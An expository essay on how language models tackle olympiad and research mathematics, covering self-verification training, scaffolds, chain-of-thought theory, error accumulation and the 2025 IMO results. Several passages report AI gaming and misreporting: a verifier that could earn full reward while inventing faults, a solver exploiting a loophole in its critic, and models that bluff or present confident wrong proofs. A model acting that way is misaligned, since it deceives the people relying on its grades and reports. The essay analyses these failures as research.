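Google and OpenAI have published little about how their 2025 models judged their own proofs, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in detail. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had observed that models trained on final answers often approve proofs with obvious flaws, so they trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its grade. They first collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the human grade and s′ is the predicted grade.

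A verifier could receive this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if the faults it reported did not exist. The team therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. After this judgment was added to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

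Next came the model that writes the proofs. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward was

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The quality term multiplies the accuracy of the self-assigned grade by the meta-verifier's score. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model presents it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model grades it 0 and correctly explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model earns the most by finding and fixing as many faults as possible before finishing. As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the results as further training data. In the last two rounds of training, repeated verification replaced human grading entirely.

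For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the most promising proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The model used the same weights for both writing and checking. Human experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real faults in its own proofs. Self-checking can therefore be informative if a laboratory trains a model to do it, though this training started from human grades.

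### Why a model's checks on itself are not independent

Huang and Yang tried to get similar behaviour from existing models through instructions alone. In their pipeline, the model writes a solution and improves it. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks the solution line by line and writes a report separating critical errors from gaps in the justification. The model can review the report and delete mistaken complaints before revising the solution. This repeats until the solution passes five checks or the pipeline rejects it. The models had no web search, code or other tools.

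The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. In the first experiments, the prompts included hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another, but the pipeline later solved both without hints by using more computation. Huang and Yang credit the method for the improvement over MathArena's scores. The comparison does not hold computation fixed, so some of the gain may have come from making more attempts.

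On harder problems, the pipeline's checks passed many flawed solutions. Luong and colleagues ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, their set of olympiad-style problems that call for full proofs. The advanced part has 30 problems, 18 of them new. The pipeline could run up to 100 times per problem, and for 28 of the 30 it found a solution that passed five checks in a row. If the checks had been independent and as accurate as those in the table above, nearly all 28 solutions would have been right, but human graders gave the pipeline 24.8% of the available marks.

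Part of the reason is that the solver and the critic are the same network. A flaw that causes the network to write a bad step will often cause it to approve that step too. Suppose that half of the wrong proofs accepted by the checker in the table contain an error of this kind, which it always misses. A second check then raises the share of right proofs from 50% to about 63%, rather than to 90%. Further checks lower that share slightly, because they reject some right proofs and never catch those wrong ones.

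A model's earlier reasoning can also mislead it when it checks a solution. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that when given only the finished solution, without the reasoning that led to it, a model finds flaws it had overlooked. They suggest that a long chain of thought may make a false conclusion look better supported than it is, or that training may encourage models to bluff, but they are not sure which explanation is right.

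Repeated repair makes the problem worse. The scaffold keeps revising the proof until the critic stops objecting, which can happen because the proof is now correct or because its error has become harder to detect. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the second outcome a "cognitive well" in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*. They examined the failures of Huang and Yang's pipeline and found that the solver had been exploiting a loophole in the critic's instructions. Huang and Yang had reported from experience that their critic seldom missed critical errors, but that may not hold for proofs revised many times against the same critic, even if it holds for first drafts.

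Dang and colleagues try to make the checks more independent without changing the model. Their scaffold prompts the model to state the doubtful step in a stalled proof as a separate conjecture. Fresh copies of the model that have not seen the proof then try to prove both the conjecture and its negation. A proof of the negation is a good reason to abandon the approach. Using fresh copies removes the influence of the earlier text but not the misconceptions the copies share, because they all have the same weights.

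These systems find it difficult to grade proofs without a reference solution. Luong and colleagues asked five models to sort 1,000 proofs into four classes of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The best, o3, was right 54% of the time, and the version of Gemini that had won gold was right 50.2% of the time. Automatic graders do much better when they have a reference solution and a marking scheme, but nobody has those for an unsolved problem.

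### What extra computation adds

The advanced part of IMO-ProofBench is the best place to compare these methods, because several teams have used it.

| System | Use of extra computation | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None beyond its own chain of thought | 17.6% | Luong and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's pipeline | Up to 100 runs of checking and repair | 24.8% | Luong and colleagues |
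| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Parallel reasoning, public version | 37.6% | Luong and colleagues |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 64 proofs with 64 checks each, then revision | 61.9% | Dang and colleagues |
| Deep Think, 2025 gold-medal version | Parallel reasoning | 65.7% | Luong and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Dang and colleagues' pipeline | Conjectures tested by fresh copies | 87.6% | Dang and colleagues |
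| Deep Think, January 2026 version | Parallel reasoning with a very large budget | About 90% | Luong and Mirrokni |
| Aletheia | Separate writing, checking and revising | 95.1% | Feng and colleagues |

The rows use different models as well as different methods, and Dang and colleagues relied mostly on an automatic grader. Google DeepMind built the benchmark and used it to guide development of its own olympiad model, which may have inflated the Gemini scores. Still, that model did almost as well on the 18 new problems (61.1%) as on six from a 2025 American olympiad (69%). Grok 4's "heavy" version scored 76.2% on the American problems but only 11.1% on the new ones.

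Spending more does not reliably raise the score, and with the weights fixed, arranging the calls well helped more than making a large number of them. Dang and colleagues estimate that DeepSeekMath-V2's search could cost $3,000 per problem, Huang and Yang's pipeline about $300, and their own about $9. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as Huang and Yang, they more than doubled the earlier pipeline's score for less than a tenth of the price. Their scaffold also raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 23.8% on a single call to 85.7%.

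Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the effect of the computation budget more directly. They ran different versions of Deep Think without tools, once per problem at each of many budgets. Scores rose substantially as computation grew by orders of magnitude, and then levelled off. After further training, the January 2026 version matched the older version's scores with about a hundredth of the computation, and it reached higher scores at larger budgets. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, give its best score as 90%.

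These measurements are relevant to the premise that the general model and its longer reasoning caused the improvement between 2024 and 2025. Longer reasoning clearly helps, but six months of training improved results as much as a hundredfold increase in inference budget. The extra inference budget that Dean emphasised therefore probably contributed less than training did, and running an ordinary model for longer is unlikely to make it an olympiad winner.

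The limits were clearer in more advanced mathematics. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, the January model's score rose unevenly to about 38% as it used more computation. Feng and colleagues concluded that "inference-time scaling alone would not be sufficient" for research, and built Aletheia around the same model. One part writes a solution, a second checks it in ordinary language, and a third revises it. If the checker finds a critical flaw, the process starts again. Aletheia scored about 46% on the PhD-level exercises. It offered solutions to fewer than 60% of them, but more than 82% of those solutions were correct, which makes it more useful to a mathematician than a system that always produces an answer.

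Feng and colleagues also took 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had answered correctly and gave them to Deep Think, running on the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because the team included only problems it had solved. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia missed.

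Those 13 came from a trial in December 2025, when the team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It returned 212 solutions that its own checker rated as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Of the other 63, only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. On the olympiad-style problems, a later version earned 98.3% of the marks on the solutions it returned. The underlying model had improved in the meantime, but the main difference is probably that Aletheia could solve very few of the 700 problems, so its checker had far more chances to accept a wrong proof.

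### How far "single" stretches

In this argument, a single model is one set of trained weights that does all the reasoning, however many times it runs. One uninterrupted chain of thought qualifies, but that version of the claim has the least support, because Google's gold-medal entry combined several chains and even Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on a single call.

Many samples from the same weights still count as a single model, just as a contestant who starts a problem over ten times is still one contestant. But the model itself must choose among the samples, because otherwise the person who chooses becomes part of the system. For example, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with two versions of Gemini, on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. Most of the experts consulted judged four solutions correct in one run and five in the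 other. The headline figure of six uses whichever solution to each problem those experts identified as better.

Using the same weights as solver and critic is also compatible with the claim. Huang and Yang describe their pipeline as a "single-model paradigm", and DeepSeekMath-V2 is an even better example because its checking ability is in the weights and not just in the prompt. Unlike a proof checker, however, the critic cannot guarantee that a proof is correct.

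A scaffold is a harder case because people design it. Huang and Yang wrote instructions for grading an olympiad proof, and Dang and colleagues' code follows the sensible mathematical advice to try to refute a claim you cannot prove. Sutton warned against building in this sort of human knowledge. But these scaffolds perform no deductions. AlphaGeometry's engine could solve some problems without its neural network, whereas Huang and Yang's code would solve nothing without a model. Results from a scaffolded model therefore still support the claim that symbolic engines are unnecessary. They give less support to the idea that general models need no specialised human design, and the large differences between scaffolds suggest that the design matters a good deal.

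Whether a model that runs Python counts as a single model depends on what it runs. The Python interpreter follows rules people wrote, so it meets the definition of a symbolic engine, but nobody built it for olympiad mathematics. If the model writes its own short program to test small cases, the mathematical content comes from the model. If it loads a computer algebra package, it is using hand-built mathematical software, much as AlphaProof used Lean's tactics. Either way, the result can show that a general model with ordinary tools is the better practical choice, but not that symbolic computation is unnecessary in principle, because the system used some. Feng and colleagues found that Python only marginally helped Aletheia with calculation errors, while training it to use web search did much more to reduce invented references.

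A system that combines different models does not count as a single model. Huang and Yang had proposed mixing models because one may catch an error that another misses, which addresses the problem of shared blind spots. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which ChatGPT-5.5 Pro can consult other companies' models. The system entered the second round of First Proof, where expert referees graded the solutions. Of the nine problems the paper analyses, the system solved six at about $350 each, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone solved four at about $12 each. Two extra problems are weak evidence for mixing models, particularly at nearly thirty times the price. The result is also not evidence for symbolic engines, since the system consulted only language models.

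Even the simpler entrant, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, may not have been a single model. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, it "isn't really one model at all" but several combined in an opaque framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether these are different networks or one network in different roles. The claim about a single model is hard to test on products like this unless the company discloses how they work.

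An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions and using the results, and ten thousand agents with the same weights are still one model by this definition. They can explore far more ideas than one agent can, but they share its misconceptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents. Which other systems the agents can call on matters more than how many agents there are. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a Google DeepMind workbench in which a coordinating agent divides a research project among parallel workstreams. The design is meant to accommodate other engines, including Aletheia and AlphaProof. A result that came through Aletheia could support the single-model claim, but one that depended on AlphaProof would be a success for a neurosymbolic system, no matter how many of the agents ran on Gemini.

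### Whether models will absorb their scaffolds

Some of these distinctions may be temporary. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argued in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, that scaffolds are usually a few steps ahead of what a model can do natively, and that the model then "eats that scaffolding". He expected today's agent scaffolds to lose most of their advantage within about 12 months. He was mainly talking about software agents, and he works for a company that sells models, but some evidence from mathematics supports him. DeepSeek trained a single set of weights to perform the self-criticism that Huang and Yang had to obtain with prompts. By January 2026, Deep Think with a large budget had come within about five points of Aletheia on the olympiad-style problems. On the PhD-level exercises, Deep Think scored much lower and the gap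 was about eight points. Models may therefore absorb scaffolds first on familiar kinds of problem, while new scaffolds remain useful on harder ones.

Kilpatrick's account, however, combines two processes. In one, training changes the weights so that the model no longer needs the outside code. In the other, the company runs the code itself and sells the whole package under the model's name. He said explicitly that "the model" now means more than weights and includes search, code execution and the containers in which agents run. Only a change in the weights is relevant to whether one network can do all the reasoning. If Google put AlphaGeometry's engine behind the Gemini interface, customers would still see one model, but a hand-built symbolic program would be doing the geometry.

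## Whether a language model can do a symbolic engine's work

If symbolic parts are unnecessary in principle, a single language model with enough time to write could carry out any deduction that a symbolic engine performs. Researchers have proved something close to this for idealised transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Trained models fall short largely because they make occasional mistakes, and a long exact calculation has many steps where one can occur.

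### The argument from the brain

Dean argues for the strong claim by analogy with people. He told Latent Space that humans manipulate symbols but probably have no "symbolic representation in our heads". In his view, a brain represents things as patterns of activity across many neurons, and these patterns let us plan, reason and abandon an approach that isn't working. Artificial neural networks loosely imitate this, so he sees no reason to attach a second system that works in a completely different way.

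If Dean is right about brains, some network can reason with symbols without a separate engine. But transformers differ from brains in many ways, so a transformer may not be able to. Brains are also a poor example to follow for exact work, since most people lose their place in a long multiplication without paper and use computers for much longer calculations.

Dean's premise about brains is disputed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary. We should expect this if the mind builds thoughts out of parts, as we build sentences out of words. But a network that only associates inputs with outputs could easily learn one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network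 with the right structure could be systematic, but thought it would then just be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Paul Smolensky replied with a method for storing structure in a network without giving each symbol a place of its own. Suppose the numbers (1, 2) represent Mary, (3, 1) John, (0.6, 0.8) the role of lover and (0.8, −0.6) the role of beloved. To put Mary in a role, multiply each of her numbers by each of the role's numbers, which gives a two-by-two grid. Adding the grid for Mary as lover to the grid for John as beloved gives

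| | |
|---|---|
| 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 |

No entry in this grid belongs to Mary or John alone, but the network can still identify the lover by multiplying each row by the lover's numbers and adding. This gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which are Mary's numbers. The same operations produce a different grid for "John loves Mary", so a network that can store one thought can store the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts can be recovered from such a grid but are not actually present in it, and so cannot explain why the network behaves systematically.

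In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it tended to output 1110. People who see the same examples infer that the output equals the input for any number x. Marcus concluded that minds need explicit operations on variables like x, and that simple networks of this kind do not acquire them from examples. Transformers are better suited to this task than his network because their attention mechanism can copy any information from one position to another. But people designed that mechanism, so its success partly supports Marcus's conclusion.

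None of this shows that engineers have to build a symbolic engine. Dean could accept a network that serves as hardware for a symbol system, if training produces the symbol system. Marcus's objection is more relevant to him than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, because it raises doubts about whether training will produce one.

### What writing steps down adds

A transformer passes a text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions gather information from other positions simultaneously. The network can therefore do many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence before it produces a token.

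Suppose a network has to track five cups in a row through a long list of swaps, such as "exchange the second and fifth cups", where each swap acts on the result of the previous ones. The network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, but this takes an extra round each time the list doubles in length. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network would run out of layers on a long enough list.

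*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that make this precise. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with polynomially many gates. This means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ excludes both the cup problem and the problem in *Let Me Think!* (2025) of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

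The cup problem becomes easy if the model writes down the new order after every swap. Each update then depends only on the latest order and the next swap, so a few layers can compute it. Since every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes in sequence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on such problems, including rearrangements like the cups, and found that a few layers were enough when the networks wrote out their steps. Networks that didn't write steps failed or needed many layers.

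Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, went further and showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer writes a token recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, then searches the chain of thought, which serves as the machine's memory, for the symbol last written there.

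How much this helps depends on how many steps the transformer may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cup problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

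In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for arithmetic and systems of linear equations. A transformer of constant size can solve both by writing out its working in ordinary mathematical notation.

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and their proofs construct those weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their result doesn't imply that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well. The proofs also idealise the network slightly, for example by letting its numerical precision grow with the length of the text.

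Addition shows how far training can fall short of what a transformer could compute in theory. A circuit of fixed depth can add a long list of numbers, so in theory a transformer can do it without writing out any steps. Yet Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers without written reasoning.

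### How small errors add up

A correct symbolic engine applies its rules as reliably at the millionth step as at the first, while a language model has some chance of error at every step. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects its errors, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time.

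| Accuracy per step | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | Practically 0 | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.7% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 90% | 61% | 6,931 steps |
| 99.999% | 99% | 95% | 69,314 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues use this calculation to argue that a small gain in accuracy can make a language model reliable over much longer tasks, whereas others often use it to argue that language models will never be reliable over long tasks. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up on an ordinary test, but it makes the model reliable over tasks ten times as long.

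Checking can help even more, depending on when it happens. Suppose a perfect checker looks only at the end of a 5,000-step run. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would need about 150 complete runs on average before one passed, or some 750,000 steps. It is far cheaper to catch each error where it occurs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, do this by asking the model for the same step repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

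1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 2, the chance of choosing the wrong answer falls to about one in a million per step. The model completes 5,000 steps 99.5% of the time, doing about 10,000 steps' worth of work. A lead of three is enough for a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks remain feasible.

The formula assumes that the model is right more often than wrong on every step. If the model gets some step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three lowers its accuracy on that step to 23%.

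### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published what looked like strong evidence that models cannot follow long procedures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make as large as they liked and check move by move:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
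- **Checkers Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

The models had to list every move without running code. Reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit.

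Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, and accuracy did not improve. This finding bears most directly on symbolic engines, because they are good at carrying out a given procedure.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiment was flawed. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a list of moves for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit in the 64,000 tokens available, and models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials.

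Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the unsolvable cases and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits do not explain the main result. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi began at seven or eight disks, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepted that models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they misjudge how much room they have for output. That could explain why a list of moves stops early, but not why it has a wrong move near the beginning. The revised paper also reports that models failed to benefit from a supplied algorithm on Checkers Jumping too, a puzzle they are less likely to have memorised.

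The programs Lawsen obtained show that the models could write the algorithm, but an interpreter would have to run those programs to generate the moves. Marcus counts a language model combined with an interpreter as neurosymbolic.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on nine puzzles, attributes this sort of collapse to accumulating errors. But a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly. If that means 97% of the time, its accuracy per move was about 99.9%, and at that rate it should have solved about three-quarters of the eight-disk puzzles. It also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because the web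 contains few examples. The models' accuracy per step therefore depended on the puzzle and its size.

### Longer runs

A model's accuracy on a step also depends on what is already in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that even very large models make more mistakes when the conversation already contains their own errors. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. In September 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Addition is an easier kind of task than the puzzles because the order of the steps doesn't matter.

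Meyerson and colleagues gave each call to the model only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were, which suggests that the length of the sequence, not the individual moves, was the problem in Apple's version. With a required lead of three votes, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were wrong more often.

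This comes close to a single model doing an engine's work, because the same weights produced every move. But ordinary code broke the task into steps, passed the position from one call to the next and counted the votes. That code is far simpler than a geometry engine, though the result depended on it doing all this without error.

Voting worked because the model had no consistent difficulty with any particular Hanoi move. In Checkers Jumping, by contrast, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that with 12 or more checkers a side, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few positions, where extra votes could not help. When the votes disagree, their scaffold has the model play eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and uses those continuations to choose the next move. With 13 checkers a side, or 195 moves, o4-mini never succeeded with plain voting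 but succeeded 76% of the time with this method. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved 80% of puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves.

Pai and Xian (2026), two researchers at the company LeanMCP, left more of the control to the model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. MD5 scrambles four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and a mistake in any round ruins the result. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and carry the numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, it got 21 of 34 completed runs exactly right, equivalent to about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced a result, though the researchers had stopped some of these during development.

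Pai and Xian then replaced the tools with a second copy of the model, which answered each arithmetic question by majority vote of three. The two copies could compute the whole function without an exact arithmetic program. Most remaining failures came from the copy that kept track of the numbers. Several long runs skipped the same eight rounds, a consistent error that voting would not remove.

GPT-5.2 at low effort was the strongest model in the 2026 tests, and gpt-oss-120b is much smaller, so the best models of late 2026 can probably manage longer tasks.

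### Ability in principle and cost in practice

The theorems imply that an idealised transformer could, in principle, do the work of an engine like AlphaGeometry's. Each of the engine's deduction rules involves only a few points, so the number of statements it can derive grows polynomially with the number of points in the figure. Its Gaussian elimination also takes polynomial time. Some set of weights would therefore let the transformer write out the engine's entire run. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a person with enough time and paper could do the same.

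In practice, a language model can need a huge amount of time and text to do a symbolic engine's work. Solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns by elimination takes about 333 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Even if a model needed only one token for each multiplication and wrote 10,000 tokens per second, a speed that Dean and his hosts discussed as a target for future systems, it would take more than nine hours. The text would be hundreds of times longer than the one or two million tokens that Dean gives as the current frontier for a model's input. An uncorrected error rate of even one in a hundred million steps would probably spoil the answer.

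But a model does not need to imitate the engine to replace it, because a proof needs only the steps that lead to the goal, not everything that follows from the figure. AlphaGeometry's proof of a problem from the 2015 olympiad took 109 steps. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would complete a proof of that length without error about nine times in ten, and checking could raise that rate. Errors over long calculations are therefore unlikely to keep a language model from solving olympiad problems. For calculations with millions of steps, a model would do better to write a program and run it.

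## What the olympiad results show

In July 2025, two language models reached the gold-medal standard without a symbolic engine or a proof checker. A year later, commercially available models were getting full marks. A language model can therefore match the 2024 systems on olympiad problems, which is the weakest sense of "replace". The reasons for the improvement are much less clear, because the model, its training, the computing power and the exam all changed between 2024 and 2025.

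### The July 2025 results

Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The Decoder reports in *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* that the model worked in ordinary language, within the students' time limit and without external tools. The olympiad's coordinators graded the proofs by the criteria they use for students and confirmed that the answers were complete and correct. Luong and Lockhart note that this review did not cover the system or the process behind it, so the conditions of the run are known only from the company's account.

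OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems, also for 35 points. OpenAI had not entered officially, so it arranged for three former olympiad medallists to mark each proof independently. A score was final only when all three agreed. OpenAI says the model worked under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. OpenAI's own grading is weaker evidence than official grading, but it published the proofs, so anyone who can follow them can check them.

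Both models scored 35, that year's gold cutoff, so either would have received silver with one point less. The 2024 systems had solved four problems, so the move from silver to gold came from solving one more.

The 2025 models were faster and more convenient than AlphaProof, but they did not solve any problem as hard as the hardest one it solved in 2024. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the problems' difficulty using a scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Chen rated the five problems that the 2025 models solved at 25 or below, and the sixth, which they did not solve, at 50. He rated AlphaProof's hardest solved problem at 40. About 1% of contestants got full marks on that problem, while at least 16% did on each of the five from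 2025.

### The problem both models missed

Problem 6 of 2025 concerns a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 unit squares. Matilda places rectangular tiles along the grid lines, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Contestants had to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

The obvious plan is to leave one diagonal uncovered. No two squares just above the diagonal can share a tile, because that tile would also cover part of the diagonal. An n by n grid therefore needs n − 1 tiles above the diagonal and n − 1 below it, or 2n − 2 altogether. That makes 6 tiles for a 4 by 4 grid and 4,048 for Matilda's.

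On the 4 by 4 grid, however, five tiles are enough. Here each letter is a tile and the dots are the uncovered squares:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | · | B | B |
| A | C | C | · |
| · | C | C | D |
| E | E | · | D |

The same pinwheel pattern works whenever n is a square number. Since 2,025 is 45², Matilda can use 1,936 square tiles (44 × 44), each 45 by 45, and fill each of the four edges with 44 smaller rectangles. The total is 1,936 + 176 = 2,112, which agrees with the general formula n + 2√n − 3.

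A full solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. One proof starts by listing the column of each uncovered square, from the top row to the bottom. In the example, the list is 2, 4, 1, 3. Let a be the length of the longest increasing sequence one can pick from this list without reordering it, and b the length of the longest decreasing one. Any arrangement needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles. A theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres implies that a times b is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n, and any arrangement needs at least n + 2√n − 3 tiles.

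Extrapolating from small cases, which usually works well for models, gives the wrong answer here. On grids up to 3 by 3, no plan beats the diagonal one, so a solver who extends the pattern will arrive at 4,048. The pattern first fails at 4 by 4, and even then a solver still has to see how the pinwheel generalises and find a matching lower bound. Five contestants got perfect scores in 2025, so the problem was within reach of the best students. OpenAI's model did not produce a solution, and Alexander Wei said that it "knew" it didn't have a correct one. If so, it did better than many models of the time, which would have submitted a confident wrong proof.

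### How the public models did

Publicly available models in 2025 scored far below gold. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six of them on the olympiad problems in *MathArena*. GPT-5 fell three points short of a bronze medal, even after choosing the best of its 32 proofs for each problem. The lowest scores were 7 points for o3, 6 for o4-mini, 5 for Grok 4 and 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1. (Huang and Yang cite about 9 points for Grok 4.) One human judge who looked through some of the unfiltered proofs estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without best-of-32 selection.

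The six models did particularly badly on the geometry problem, where none averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. HAGeo, which has no neural network, solved the same problem in seconds. In mid-2025, a hand-built engine was therefore still a much better choice for olympiad geometry than any language model on sale.

Google released a version of its olympiad model to subscribers. By the company's internal grading, it scored 61% on the 2025 problems, or about 26 points, which is a bronze-medal score. Epoch AI then gave this version two harder problems from 2024, ten times each. It never solved either, although it could have seen both in training and was able to run code and search the web in the app.

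The first problem was about Turbo, a snail who has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the start, but he remembers where it was. He can always get across by his third attempt. On the first attempt, he walks along the second row until he finds its monster. If it isn't in an end column, he can go around it on the left or the right, step back underneath it, and walk straight down its column, which has no other monsters. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of the two detours is safe. If the monster is in an end column, a longer argument using a zigzag path gives the same answer.

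Deep Think gave the correct answer, three, in four of its ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. It would have scored 40% if only final answers were graded. AlphaProof also failed on the snail problem, so the result does not favour either approach.

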